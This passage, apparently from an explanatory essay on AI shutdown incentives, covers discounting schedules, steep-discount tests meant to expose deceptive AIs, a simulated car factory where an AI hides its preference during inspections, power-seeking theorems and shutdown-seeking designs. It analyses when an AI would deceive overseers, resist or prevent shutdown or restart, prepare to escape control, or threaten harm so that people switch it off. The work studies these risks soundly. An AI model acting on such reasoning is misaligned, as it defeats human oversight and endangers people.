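R(t) = 100(1 − (t/30)⁴),

which starts at 100 and reaches zero on day 30. The table gives the cost of a five-day delay for an agent that does not discount. The last column assumes a single attempt, and gives the chance of success above which the agent would rather try now than wait five days for certainty.

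| Delay starts on | Shutdown reward that day | Reward lost in five days | Chance above which the agent tries now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 | 0.08 | 99.92% |
| Day 5 | 99.9 | 1.2 | 98.8% |
| Day 10 | 98.8 | 5.0 | 94.9% |
| Day 15 | 93.8 | 13.5 | 85.6% |
| Day 20 | 80.2 | 28.5 | 64.5% |
| Day 25 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 0% |

Because the discount curve is flat at the start, the agent loses less than a tenth of a point by spending the first five days on research, compared with about 28 points if it starts on day 20. If control of the clock is worth 1,000 points to it, a five-day attempt starting on day 0 is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only about 1 in 12,000. An attempt starting on day 20 would need a 3 per cent chance.

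An agent on this schedule would therefore do its research as early as possible, whereas an agent trying to block an unrewarded shutdown would wait until the last safe moment. Operators would need to watch the first agent most closely in the first ten days, when it has the most time left and its behaviour gives them the least cause for concern. If the agent also discounts at 1 per cent a day, it loses about 5 points from a five-day delay even at the start, so discounting partly makes up for a flat schedule. Designers can't count on this, because they may not know how a trained agent discounts.

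The original proposal makes the problem worse than necessary because the agent works for one day but its shutdown reward stays nearly flat for about a month. The agent then has four weeks with no work to do and almost nothing to lose by waiting. A schedule that stayed flat for the first day and then fell by 20 points a day would protect the work equally well, and a five-day project begun after work would use up the entire reward. For longer tasks, designers could reward the agent for each day's work. An agent that receives 4 points a day would then lose 20 by spending five days on research, however flat the schedule is, unless it can work and do research at the same time. None of these changes limits how much the agent could gain by controlling the clock.

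### Very steep discounting as a test

A moderate discount rate may discourage long projects, while an extreme one might lead an agent to reveal its harmful intentions. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* proposes using extreme discounting in testing. In its example, a paperclip-making AI could steal resources to make ten extra paperclips but doesn't. Perhaps the safety precautions worked, but the AI may also have reasoned that stealing would get it switched off, while good behaviour would earn it trust and let it turn the Earth into 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips next week.

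The post's remedy is a discount rate of about 35 per cent an hour, so that each hour of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.65. A week has 168 hours, and 0.65¹⁶⁸ is about 3.7 × 10⁻³². The planet's worth of paperclips next week has a present value of about 0.0002, compared with 10 for the paperclips the AI can make now. The AI therefore steals the resources now, and the testers learn what it is like.

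The result depends on how long the takeover would last. At this rate, the two options are equally good if the AI needs about 143 hours (just under six days), so an AI that could do it in five days would still wait. The post suggests a higher rate for faster AIs. For a one-day takeover, the rate would have to be about 92 per cent an hour.

A second version adds diminishing reward. The first paperclip gives a reward of 1, and each one after that gives half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 2. Ten paperclips now give 1.998. Converting the whole universe one minute later gives a discounted reward of 2 × 0.65^(1/60) = 1.986, so the AI takes the ten paperclips. It would choose to convert the universe only if it could do so within about eight seconds.

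Most of the improvement comes from the limit on total reward. Ten paperclips earn 99.9 per cent of all the reward the AI could get, so with this reward a discount rate of 1 per cent a day would expose any AI that needs more than about two hours and twenty minutes to take over. If a takeover needs a week, 5 per cent a year would be enough, which is close to the rates used in finance. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the research organisation Forethought suggests that companies train AIs in general use to value each additional unit of money or computing power less than the last. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, by contrast, and has an even chance of a successful takeover, would cooperate only in exchange for more than half the universe.

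The post's author worries that an AI with the test's steep discount rate may never become intelligent, because thinking and self-improvement bring no immediate reward. The arithmetic supports this. At 35 per cent an hour, a two-hour project has to multiply the AI's reward by 2.4 to be worthwhile, a ten-hour project by 74 and a one-day project by about 31,000. A shutdown-seeking agent with a single attempt and a 90 per cent chance of success would wait at most 15 minutes to make success certain. Such impatience is welcome in a finished system but a problem for the test, which is meant to examine a capable one. Testers might avoid the problem by training the AI before making it impatient, if they could set a trained system's discount rate. The post acknowledges that the test won't work unless designers can impose a reward on their AI.

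Another commenter points out that the AI is indifferent to everything after its horizon, not only to the number of paperclips. It will carry out a plan that makes a few paperclips immediately and destroys the universe tomorrow. The test is therefore safe only if its precautions can contain a reckless AI, whereas a patient AI might have behaved well during the test.

The objection about usefulness is harder to answer, because people care about next week and a useful assistant has to care about it too. Designers would therefore eventually have to remove the steep discounting, and the patient AI they then release has a motive to wait that the tested AI lacked. A test of this kind could still reveal an AI's dangerous aims, or show that a particular lock fails against an AI trying to open it, but it couldn't show that the AI will behave well once it is patient.

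### Deception in a simulated car factory

A small simulation, posted in a comment on an online discussion of deceptive alignment, shows the same trade-off at an ordinary discount rate. A deceptively aligned AI is a misaligned one that behaves well only while people are checking. In the simulation, an AI controls a car factory for 25 steps. It values petrol cars at 1 and electric cars at 0, but its overseer prefers electric cars. The overseer inspects every nth car and, if it runs on petrol, reprograms the AI to prefer electric ones. The scores in the comment correspond to a discount factor of 0.9 per step.

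With an inspection every ten steps, the AI made electric cars for the inspections and petrol cars the rest of the time. When the overseer inspected every car, the AI made a petrol car at once and accepted reprogramming, because hiding its preference would never have let it make one. In several runs, the last inspection fell at step 24 or 25, when the AI had at most one more car left to make. It preferred making a petrol car immediately, worth 1, to making one at the next step, worth 0.9. A known end date can therefore lead an AI to reveal its preference, as a steep discount rate can.

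The AI would have revealed itself sooner if it had been more impatient. If the overseer inspects every second car and the factory runs for a long time, an AI that passes an inspection gives up 1 now and gains γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …. Passing is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.62. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a simpler case, in which a button gives an agent 1 now and takes away 10 in the next episode, so the agent presses it only if γ is below 0.1. The discount rate that makes an AI reveal itself thus depends on what the AI expects to gain by waiting, which testers may not know.

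### The power-seeking theorems at high and low γ

These examples all assume a particular reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, asked what agents do across a wide range of rewards. They define an agent's power in a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (V(s, γ) − m).

Here V is the highest discounted reward the agent can get from s, averaged over reward functions drawn at random, and m is the average reward of a single state. Subtracting m removes the reward of the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

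One of their examples is a small version of the choice between acting now and becoming more capable first. An agent in one state can move directly to either of two final states, where it will stay. An agent in another state must wait one step, but can then choose among three final states. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two averages 2/3 and the best of three averages 3/4, while the waiting step averages 1/2. The extra option gives the agent more power only if γ is above 2/3.

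The same formula limits how long the wait can be. An agent that waits d steps can have more power than the agent with two immediate options only if γ^d is above 1/3, even if waiting lets it choose from so many states that it can count on a reward of almost 1. With γ = 0.99 that allows a wait of up to 109 steps, and with γ = 0.9 only ten.

In their main theorems, Turner and colleagues prove that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to lead to parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states. In a standard textbook grid with one state treated as shutdown, the best policy avoids that state for 10/11 of reward functions. If avoiding shutdown requires preventive action, the best policy includes that action for the same fraction, however complicated the action is. But at γ = 0, every action is best for the same share of reward functions. The paper leaves open what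 happens between these values, and Turner and colleagues also warn that trained agents rarely follow the best policy.

In a 2021 version of the work, the theorems on keeping options open hold for every γ below 1, as Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. But they apply only when the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, with the same timing. An option that the agent can reach only after a delay is not a copy of one available now, so the theorems don't close the gap for becoming more capable, which takes time. Turner and his co-authors also conjecture that agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they limit this conjecture to γ close to 1.

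Thorstad doubts that even the far-sighted results support the worry that AIs will take power from humanity. Resisting shutdown is not the same as seizing resources, and the theorems do not show that one leads to the other. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that agents will tend to enter it. That would mean either that designers have an easy way to make agents retire or that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

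Another objection concerns agents rewarded for shutdown. The theorems compare a reward function with versions of it that swap the rewards of different states. If an agent's highest reward is for shutting down, most of these swaps produce an agent that avoids shutdown, but the original agent still wants to shut down. The swapped versions matter only if training could easily have produced one of them, which Thorstad thinks is unlikely for an intelligent system with reasonable training. The theorems do not settle this, because it depends on how well training works.

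Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and treats power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and more, and is almost certain to if it expands that range in every direction.

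Many positions can't be ranked in this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it with the first kind and has an 11/12 chance of avoiding it with the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it with the first kind and a 1/4 chance with the second. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, nobody can say which kind it would choose.

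If an agent's shutdown reward falls over time, delaying shutdown to do research may open up many new outcomes, but it removes the one the agent values most, "shut down today". Neither set of options contains the other, so power alone doesn't predict the choice. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless its prospects without seeking power are already very good. That exception covers an agent that can easily reach its off switch and can't earn more than its shutdown reward.

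Horizons also affect how closely agents' interests align. Edouard Harris simulated two agents on a grid and looked at whether positions useful to one, averaged over many goals, were also useful to the other. Forbidding the agents to share a square made short-sighted agents' interests more aligned and far-sighted agents' interests less aligned.

### Why a shorter horizon can be worse before it is better

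The second commenter on the 2021 LessWrong question thought that, for an agent that wants what people want, harm first grows and then shrinks as the agent's horizon gets shorter. If so, shortening an agent's horizon does not always make it safer, despite evidence that far-sighted agents tend to seek power.

In a simple model, a forest left alone gives people a benefit of 1 a day forever, starting today, which the agent values at 1/(1 − γ). The agent could instead spend d days preparing to strip the forest, with no benefit in the meantime, and then produce a single benefit of 50, which it values at 50γ^d.

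| Discount factor per day | Value of keeping the forest | Value of stripping it after 5 days | Value of stripping it after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 47.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29.5 | 45 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that needs five days to strip the forest will do so if its discount factor is between about 0.53 and 0.98. Below that range it leaves the forest alone, because five days is too long to wait. An agent that needs only one day strips the forest if its discount factor is between 0.02 and 0.98. Greater capability barely changes the discount factor below which an agent becomes harmful, but it greatly lowers the one below which the agent is too impatient to do harm. The commenter thought even a horizon of seconds would be risky for an extremely capable AI.

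If the agent's goals are bad to begin with, shortening its horizon need not increase the harm first. A far-sighted paperclip maker is already about as dangerous as it can be, so a shorter horizon can add little danger. The later part of the argument still applies, because how short a horizon must be to make the agent harmless depends on how much it can do in that time. In the forest model, a horizon that is safe when the agent needs five days to do the job may no longer be safe if it learns to do the job in one.

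Designers also have to make sure that the system's horizon is as short as they intended. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a forum post on agents that do not plan ahead, cites work by Krueger and colleagues showing that short-term rewards and a discount factor of zero do not completely remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour. The commenter on the 2021 question similarly argued that a language model trained only to predict the next word probably learns to anticipate the rest of the sentence, because doing so helps it predict that word.

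A system with a truly short horizon would still need a way to do useful work. The commenter suggested having people judge each possible action and using only that judgement as the system's reward. People would then supply the foresight, and the system would have no reason to sacrifice reward now for more later. But a system that learns to predict people's judgements very accurately may have to plan ahead as they do, which could bring back the long-term planning the short horizon was supposed to remove.

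## Agents whose main goal is to be shut down

Steep discounting discourages long preparation by making an AI give less weight to everything distant, including the work people want from it. Several researchers have proposed instead giving the AI the goal of being shut down. Such an AI has no use for the extra years it could gain by taking power, but it may still try to become more capable if that would help it bring about its shutdown.

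### How adding a constant to every reward can reverse a choice

In most models, adding the same number to every reward leaves an agent's choices unchanged. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found an exception in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. AIXI predicts its future with a mixture of programs, some of which stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to its next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. They prove that the agent then behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward.

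An agent receives no reward after shutdown, so shutdown is worth 0 to it even when designers shift all the other rewards. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per day receives a reward of 1 each day it runs. Running forever is worth 100, so the agent avoids shutdown. If its designers subtract 2 from each daily reward, it receives −1 a day and running forever is worth −100, so the agent seeks shutdown. The same subtraction would not affect its choice between two endless jobs, because the value of both would fall by 200.

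Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a safeguard that shuts an AI down automatically when it becomes dangerous. Once the agent was competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so rather than improve itself further. They add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that designing a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself is a significant challenge. Until the agent is competent enough to do so, becoming more capable may be its only way to escape the negative rewards.

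Penalizing an agent for each day it runs does not make it hurry any more than ordinary discounting does. With a penalty of 1 a day and a discount factor of 0.99, shutting down after T days is worth −100 + 100 × 0.99^T. Apart from the constant −100, this is the discounted value of a fixed shutdown reward of 100, so the earlier stopping rule applies unchanged. An agent that does not discount is more worrying, because if a failed attempt would leave it running forever, the total penalty for failure would be unlimited, and the agent would accept a very long delay for a tiny improvement in its chance of success.

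Failed attempts to shut down also change what an agent believes. AIXI must learn how its environment works, but it cannot learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that each risk AIXI survives makes it more confident that its environment is safe. They also prove that its estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true danger. An agent of this kind that wanted to die and kept failing through bad luck would conclude that its method does not work, and would look for another method or for the ability to find one.

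Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the interpretation behind these results, which treats missing probability as a chance of death. They think it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death. Designers of ordinary systems do not need the interpretation, because they can penalize each step of running and let shutdown end the penalties. Simple game-playing agents already respond to similar incentives. *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, an August 2026 blog post by Slime Mold Time Mold, cites an agent in the game *Road Runner* that killed itself at the end of level 1 to avoid losing in level 2.

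### Shutdown as payment for work

An AI whose only goal is to shut down would be useless if it could do so at once. Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose blocking its access to the off switch until it has done enough work. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment", because the AI does not share people's goals but has to serve them to reach its own. The goal also acts as a tripwire, because an AI that develops a dangerous ability should be able to use it to reach the switch, and will shut down instead of harming anyone.

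Goldstein and Robinson also argue that such an AI has unusually little reason to gather power. An AI that has to make at least a thousand paperclips may make a million and still be only 99.999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It can always use more resources to check its work or make spares, until it is competing with humanity for them. They call this entrenchment. An AI that has shut down can't entrench, because it can't do anything. Nor can an AI wrongly believe that it has shut down, since anything that is still thinking has not shut down.

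Any entrenchment would therefore have to come before the attempt. An AI might fear that a failed attempt would be its last, and try to disempower humanity first. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people might block this, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable. Their reply holds when the switch is within reach. An AI with a 99 per cent chance of shutting down now can gain at most one percentage point by preparing. If there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that people would respond by permanently preventing its shutdown, preparing makes shutdown less likely, even before counting the delay.

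They add that people who notice an attempt to take power could let the AI shut down. This weakens the deterrent, as in the earlier example of forced shutdown, because the AI gets what it wants whether or not its plan works.

The argument against gathering power is much weaker when the switch is out of reach, and the AI does useful work only while it is. Suppose the AI has a fixed shutdown reward and a discount factor of 0.99 per day. It can earn its shutdown by completing a task of w days, or first spend d days becoming capable enough to reach the switch by itself. If that fails, it starts the task from the beginning. The project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above

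(1/γ^d − 1)/(1/γ^w − 1).

The table gives this chance for a 20-day project. In the last column, operators never let an AI that tried and failed earn its shutdown.

| Length of the task | Chance needed if failure only loses time | Chance needed if failure also forfeits the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | the project is never worthwhile | the project is never worthwhile |
| 30 days | 63% | 90% |
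| 60 days | 27% | 67% |
| 365 days | 0.6% | 3.1% |

An AI with a ten-day task just does it, but an AI with a year of work ahead has good reason to try the shortcut, even if the attempt will probably fail.

Impatience makes this worse, although in most of the earlier cases it discouraged the AI from becoming more capable. Both routes end in shutdown, and an impatient agent has a stronger preference for the quicker one. With a year-long task and a discount factor of 0.999, the AI would need a 4.6 per cent chance of success to try the quicker route, compared with 0.6 per cent at 0.99. A shutdown reward that falls over time has the same effect. If it reached zero after 100 days, a year of honest work would earn the AI nothing, and any chance of getting out within 100 days would be better. A falling reward discourages delay, so it discourages becoming more capable only when the AI has a quicker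 way to be shut down.

According to Slime Mold Time Mold, the design works only if the task is easier for the AI than shutting itself down, and shutting itself down is easier than killing people. An AI that can improve itself may change this order of difficulty, so designers would have to make sure that the order still holds after any improvement the AI could complete before finishing its task.

Goldstein and Robinson agree that the easiest path to shutdown should be doing what people ask. They doubt that a shutdown-seeking AI would want dangerous abilities more than other AIs do, because such abilities help with most goals. Even if it did, they think it might still be safer, since it would use those abilities only to shut down. In an early draft of their paper, posted on LessWrong in May 2023, they also consider giving the AI the goal of either not developing the dangerous ability or shutting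 down. The AI would satisfy this goal by staying as it is, so it would have no reason to improve or to work for its shutdown. Designers would therefore need some other way to motivate it.

The simplest remedy is to keep the tasks short. Operators could divide a year's work into ten-day tasks, let the AI shut down after each one, and restart it for the next. This works only if the AI does not mind being restarted.

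### The fear of being switched on again

Readers of the LessWrong draft repeatedly raised the problem that an AI that wants to stay off forever might disempower humanity before shutting down, or start a nuclear war so that nobody is left to restart it. Goldstein and Robinson think an AI that seeks only temporary shutdown is more dangerous, because it might set up defences to protect itself while off, especially if it has other goals to return to. An AI that seeks permanent shutdown has less to protect. Slime Mold Time Mold likewise thinks that an AI that wants to sleep might build guards against being woken, while one that wants to die would not need to.

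But an AI consists of files that people can copy and store. After it is switched off, people who have the files can load them again. An AI that wants permanent shutdown may therefore have to deal with the copies and the people who hold them. The later section on copies and successors discusses which copies it would count as itself.

An AI's incentive to avoid a restart depends on what earns it reward. If it receives a single reward for its first shutdown, later restarts don't affect its reward. But a commenter on the draft pointed out that once somebody restarts this AI, it has already reached its goal and may do anything. If it receives a reward for every shutdown, it has an incentive to be restarted, and would gain by controlling both its shutdown and restart switches and turning itself off and on forever. Goldstein and Robinson warn that training could accidentally produce this kind of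 AI.

An AI that is penalised for every day it runs has a reason to stay off, but the strength of that reason depends greatly on what would happen after a restart. Suppose the penalty is 1 a day, the discount factor is 0.99, and there is a 1 per cent chance each day that operators restart the AI. If it can always shut itself down again after a day, the expected discounted penalty from all future restarts is about 1, so it would spend no more than about a day preventing them. If the first restart would leave it running forever without an off switch, the expected discounted penalty is about 50, and it would spend up to 68 days making sure that nobody could restart it.

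Operators can therefore remove most of the fear by making shutdown equally easy every time they start the AI. But the AI also has to believe that they will do so, and the operators have an obvious reason to make the next shutdown harder if the last one came before the AI had done any useful work.

### Provoking people into switching it off

The quickest way for such an agent to get shut down may be to alarm the people in charge. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues objected that shutdown-seeking agents would manipulate people into pressing the button. A commenter on the draft described a worse case, in which the AI causes serious harm because people reliably switch off harmful AIs. If the AI's task is hard, failing catastrophically may be much easier than succeeding.

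Another reader replied that any AI whose goals depend on human behaviour might make threats. The commenter answered that an AI whose goal is to make staples, and which threatens to blow up a building unless it gets money for a factory, risks being switched off, which would end its staple-making. An AI whose goal is to be shut down takes no such risk, because switching it off is both the natural defence and what it demands. People also have more reason to give in to it, since switching it off stops the threat directly, whereas paying the staple-maker means trusting it to keep its word.

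An AI that can provoke people into shutting it down has less need to become more capable, but the harm may be just as serious. Goldstein and Robinson treat provocation as a sign that designers have set up the AI's surroundings badly. The failure ends in a shutdown, so the designers can correct the mistake and try again. This argument is convincing in their example, where the AI makes disturbing pictures instead of cute ones, but less so if the first provocation kills people.

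They also suggest a slow shutdown for an AI that misbehaves. Operators would reduce its computing power until it could do almost nothing, but delay the final shutdown. With a fixed reward and ordinary discounting, the delay has to last about as long as the work the AI is trying to avoid, so nine or ten days for a ten-day task and about a year for a year-long one. An AI that does not discount would be indifferent to any delay unless its shutdown reward also fell. One reader proposed the opposite policy, a commitment to shut the AI down immediately after any plausible threat. That would limit the harm from each threat but make threats the fastest way for the AI to get shut down.

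In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson also consider two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the AI wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid. Operators could then threaten a misbehaving AI with the sad kind. But this gives the AI a reason to disable one of its off switches, which is the problem the approach was meant to avoid.

Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault for an AI to cause its own shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of their shutdown button, and proves that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often do one or the other, even when they must sacrifice something they value to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that agents not cause the button to be pressed, because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions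 would lead to catastrophe. That defence covers an AI that warns people about a danger, but not one that creates a danger so that people will shut it down.

Manipulation also makes an AI less useful, a loss that Goldstein and Robinson call a safety tax. Firms may build more dangerous systems instead to avoid this loss. They could also avoid it by using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, to check that the process is safe, and then building AIs with other goals for general use. Those AIs would have no tripwire.

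### Training an AI to want shutdown

These arguments assume that the AI has the goal its designers intended. Goldstein and Robinson think shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold, and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. But the AI might learn to value pressing the button for its own sake, and disable the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing the button.

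A reward for getting close to shutdown can have a similar effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) is about problems with reward functions learned from people's choices. People often prefer a situation because of what it will lead to, and common methods wrongly treat this as a preference for the situation itself. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely because its learned reward function rewarded it for being there.

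Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI that is supposed to shut down. If the AI is rewarded for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward. They say such errors are severe when the agent can rarely return to the real goal but can easily return to a step on the way. Shutdown is an extreme case, since the AI can usually collect the reward for it only once. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day and a shutdown reward of 100, the AI does better by standing beside the button than by pressing it if standing there earns more than 1 a day. With a factor of 0.999, it needs to earn only more than 0.1 a day. The AI would then have the usual motive to stay on and to become capable of preventing anyone from switching it off.

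### A safety valve for dangerous capability

Eric Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) names a related proposal after a character in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that exists to complete one task and then vanishes. The AI wants to do its task but wants to shut down even more, and it can shut itself down by solving a separate problem. That problem should be too hard for an AI of the intended ability but easy for a dangerous one. Zhang acknowledges that there may be no problem of suitable difficulty, and that the proposal may motivate the AI to acquire the abilities that the arrangement is meant to detect. Zhang also notes that wanting not to exist might make the AI suffer, if it has experiences.

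One commenter argued that a clever AI would rather not have been created, and would refuse to work for its shutdown because people would not create AIs that refuse. Zhang replied that if such an AI shut itself down, the tripwire would have worked. The commenter also described a more limited version, a kind of fire alarm, in which developers would train increasingly capable AIs that want only to shut down, and stop when one succeeded. Zhang thought this was better than the original proposal, but the commenter did not expect it to work either.

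Conitzer develops a similar proposal in more detail and calls it a shutdown safety valve. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to do a useful task. It works inside an inner barrier, which is deliberately weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability would get through it quickly. A simple, fast and reliable shutdown button sits behind this barrier, and an outer barrier, as strong as the designers can make it, surrounds both. Each dangerous ability needs its own quick way to the button. For instance, an AI that could manipulate its users should find it easier to use that skill to reach the button than to carry out the manipulation.

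Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety. He describes an AI by a list of its levels of ability in different areas. For every dangerous list of abilities, there has to be a strictly lower one that meets four assumptions:

- (a) An AI with the lower abilities, or any greater ones, can get through the inner barrier.
- (b) Before building a dangerous AI, people will build one whose abilities lie between the two lists, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger.
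- (c) That AI will immediately go through the barrier and press the button.
- (d) People will then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, because an earlier AI would have shut itself down and people would have stopped development at that point. Conitzer grants that they are strong assumptions and presents the theorem mainly to show how much has to go right.

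The theorem compares AIs that people build one after another, so an AI that improves itself needs separate treatment. If its abilities grow gradually, it gets through the barrier before it is dangerous and, under assumption (c), presses the button, so its own research triggers the safety valve. If its abilities grow in one leap, the first AI able to reach the button is already dangerous, and nobody has seen a weaker one press it.

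Assumption (c) rules out the delay Conitzer worries about, in which an AI that can already reach the button prepares first. A reliable button removes most of the reason to prepare, but the AI may still delay if higher-level instructions or training have taught it always to complete every objective. It may then postpone shutdown until it has done the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps by making major changes in the world.

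Assumption (c) also depends on (d). Conitzer worries that people will respond to a shutdown by restarting the AI behind a stronger barrier, and that competition will push them to take greater risks each time. An AI that expects this has reason to prevent the restart before it presses the button. In the earlier example, an AI that expected to lose its switch after a restart would spend up to 68 days preventing the restart. An AI that trusts its operators not to restart it might press the button at once.

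Conitzer also worries that people may come to depend on an AI that works well for years before it finds its way out. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI solves either right away or never, which also removes the reward for slow, persistent work on the barrier. But "never" applies only if the AI's abilities stay the same. An AI that can improve itself has a reason to become more capable if it can't solve the puzzle today.

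### Time spent looking for the way out

An AI whose primary goal is to be shut down may neglect its task and spend all its time looking for a way to achieve shutdown. Conitzer thinks designers can set up the AI's situation so that its best plan is to give up after a short search and work, at least for a good while. But if "primary" means that even the smallest chance of shutdown takes priority over any amount of work, the AI never has a reason to stop searching, so designers have to give the two goals comparable values.

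Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 for each day it works on its task. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, working forever is worth 100. The AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an exit exists, and that if it does, each day of searching has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. The AI receives no reward on days it spends searching. If shutdown is worth 1,100, the AI searches for six days, after which the chance of success is too small to justify losing another day's reward. If shutdown is worth 110, the AI doesn't search at all, but it will still press a shutdown button within reach.

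The lower shutdown reward makes the AI more useful, but an AI that became more than 10 per cent better at its task would earn more by working forever than by shutting down, so it would choose to keep running. With a shutdown reward of 1,100, it would have to become more than eleven times as productive before that happened. A larger shutdown reward therefore gives more protection against an AI that improves at its task, but it also makes the AI spend longer looking for a way to shut down and gives it a stronger reason to become capable of doing so.

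## Agents with a task and a shutdown deadline

Designers who make shutdown an AI's main goal have to stop it from looking for the off switch when it should be working. They could instead give the AI an ordinary task for a fixed time and penalise it only if it is still running when the time is up. davidad (2022) proposes such a design, called a shutdown timer, in *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*. The design is an answer to Russell's slogan about fetching coffee, since an AI that values only today's coffee loses nothing if it is switched off tomorrow.

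### How the shutdown timer works

Suppose the task lasts τ steps and the agent's reward at each step is between a minimum m and a maximum M. The agent does not discount. When the time limit has passed, it receives 0 if it has shut down and

−C · τ · (M − m)

if it is still running. The difference between the best and worst totals the agent could collect on the task is τ(M − m), so the penalty is C times everything at stake in the task. If the agent has some plan that is certain to shut it down in time, then an optimal agent shuts down in time with a probability of at least 1 − 1/C.

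The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best plan shuts the agent down with a probability p that is less than 1 − 1/C. This plan earns at most τM on the task, and its chance of incurring the penalty is more than 1/C. Its expected total is therefore less than

τM − (1/C) · C · τ(M − m) = τm.

The plan that is certain to shut the agent down never incurs the penalty, and it earns at least τm however badly it does the task. It is therefore better than the plan assumed to be best, which is a contradiction.

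The post's example is a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry. Suppose it earns up to 1 point a minute and C is 100, so the penalty for not shutting down in time is 1,000 points. The robot then shuts down in time with a probability of at least 99 per cent. A plan with only a 98 per cent chance could expect at most 10 − 20 = −10 points, and the robot could get 0 by switching itself off at the start. The robot would often do better than 99 per cent, because each tenth of a percentage point is worth as much as a minute of folding. For example, it would stop after nine minutes if working through the tenth lowered its chance of shutting down in time by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

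Turner and colleagues proved that agents with random goals tend to avoid shutdown, assuming that the reward for a state does not depend on the date. With the timer, the reward does depend on the date, but the agent is still time-consistent because the limit is a fixed point in time.

Unlike a shutdown button, however, a timer doesn't let operators stop the agent early, and the agent may resist if they try. But the time limit arrives whatever the agent does, so the agent has no button to manipulate. Thornley shows that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate their shutdown buttons. An agent on a timer would never give up more to avoid an early shutdown than it could still gain before the limit.

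### Becoming more capable before the deadline

The shutdown deadline removes the largest incentive considered so far, an endless future of reward. If taking over the world takes at least a day, a robot that has ten minutes to fold laundry before it shuts down has no reason to try.

Projects that bring a benefit before the deadline remain attractive to the agent. davidad imagines that the robot could protect itself against early shutdown in two minutes, which would leave eight minutes for folding and reduce its reward by a fifth. The protection is worthwhile if the robot would otherwise expect a more than 20 per cent chance of an early shutdown.

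This figure applies if the robot loses its entire reward when it is shut down early. Suppose instead the robot keeps what it has already earned, and an early shutdown is equally likely at any moment in the ten minutes. The risk must then be above about 59 per cent, because a late interruption takes away little of the reward and the robot is still unprotected while it prepares.

An agent's motive to prepare for a scheduled shutdown weakens as the deadline approaches. With four minutes left, two minutes of preparation would use up half of the remaining reward, so it would be worthwhile only if the robot expected at least an even chance of losing all of that reward otherwise. With two minutes left, preparation is pointless because it would take all the remaining time.

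The same arithmetic applies to research that makes the agent better at its task. To be worthwhile, two minutes of research at the start of a ten-minute task has to make the agent more than 1.25 times as productive for the remaining eight. A week of research at the start of a year-long task only has to make it about 1.02 times as productive for the rest of the year, so the timer gives the agent little reason to skip the research.

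*Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar point about AIs that seek reward only within an episode, the period over which training adds up their reward. Such an AI should find it easier than one with unlimited aims to get 99 per cent of the available reward without destructive power-seeking. But this is less reassuring for longer episodes, and developers may need long episodes to train AIs for long tasks.

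davidad accepts that the timer suits only limited tasks. An agent with enough ability and time to save the world would also have enough to take control of it, and would probably prefer control, which would secure its reward for the rest of the period. The damage could last long after the agent had shut down.

For longer tasks, one commenter suggested that the agent pause itself after a set number of seconds so that somebody could decide whether to give it more time. davidad agreed, provided that training does not pass credit for the later periods back to the agent deciding whether to pause.

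### Spare time before a deadline

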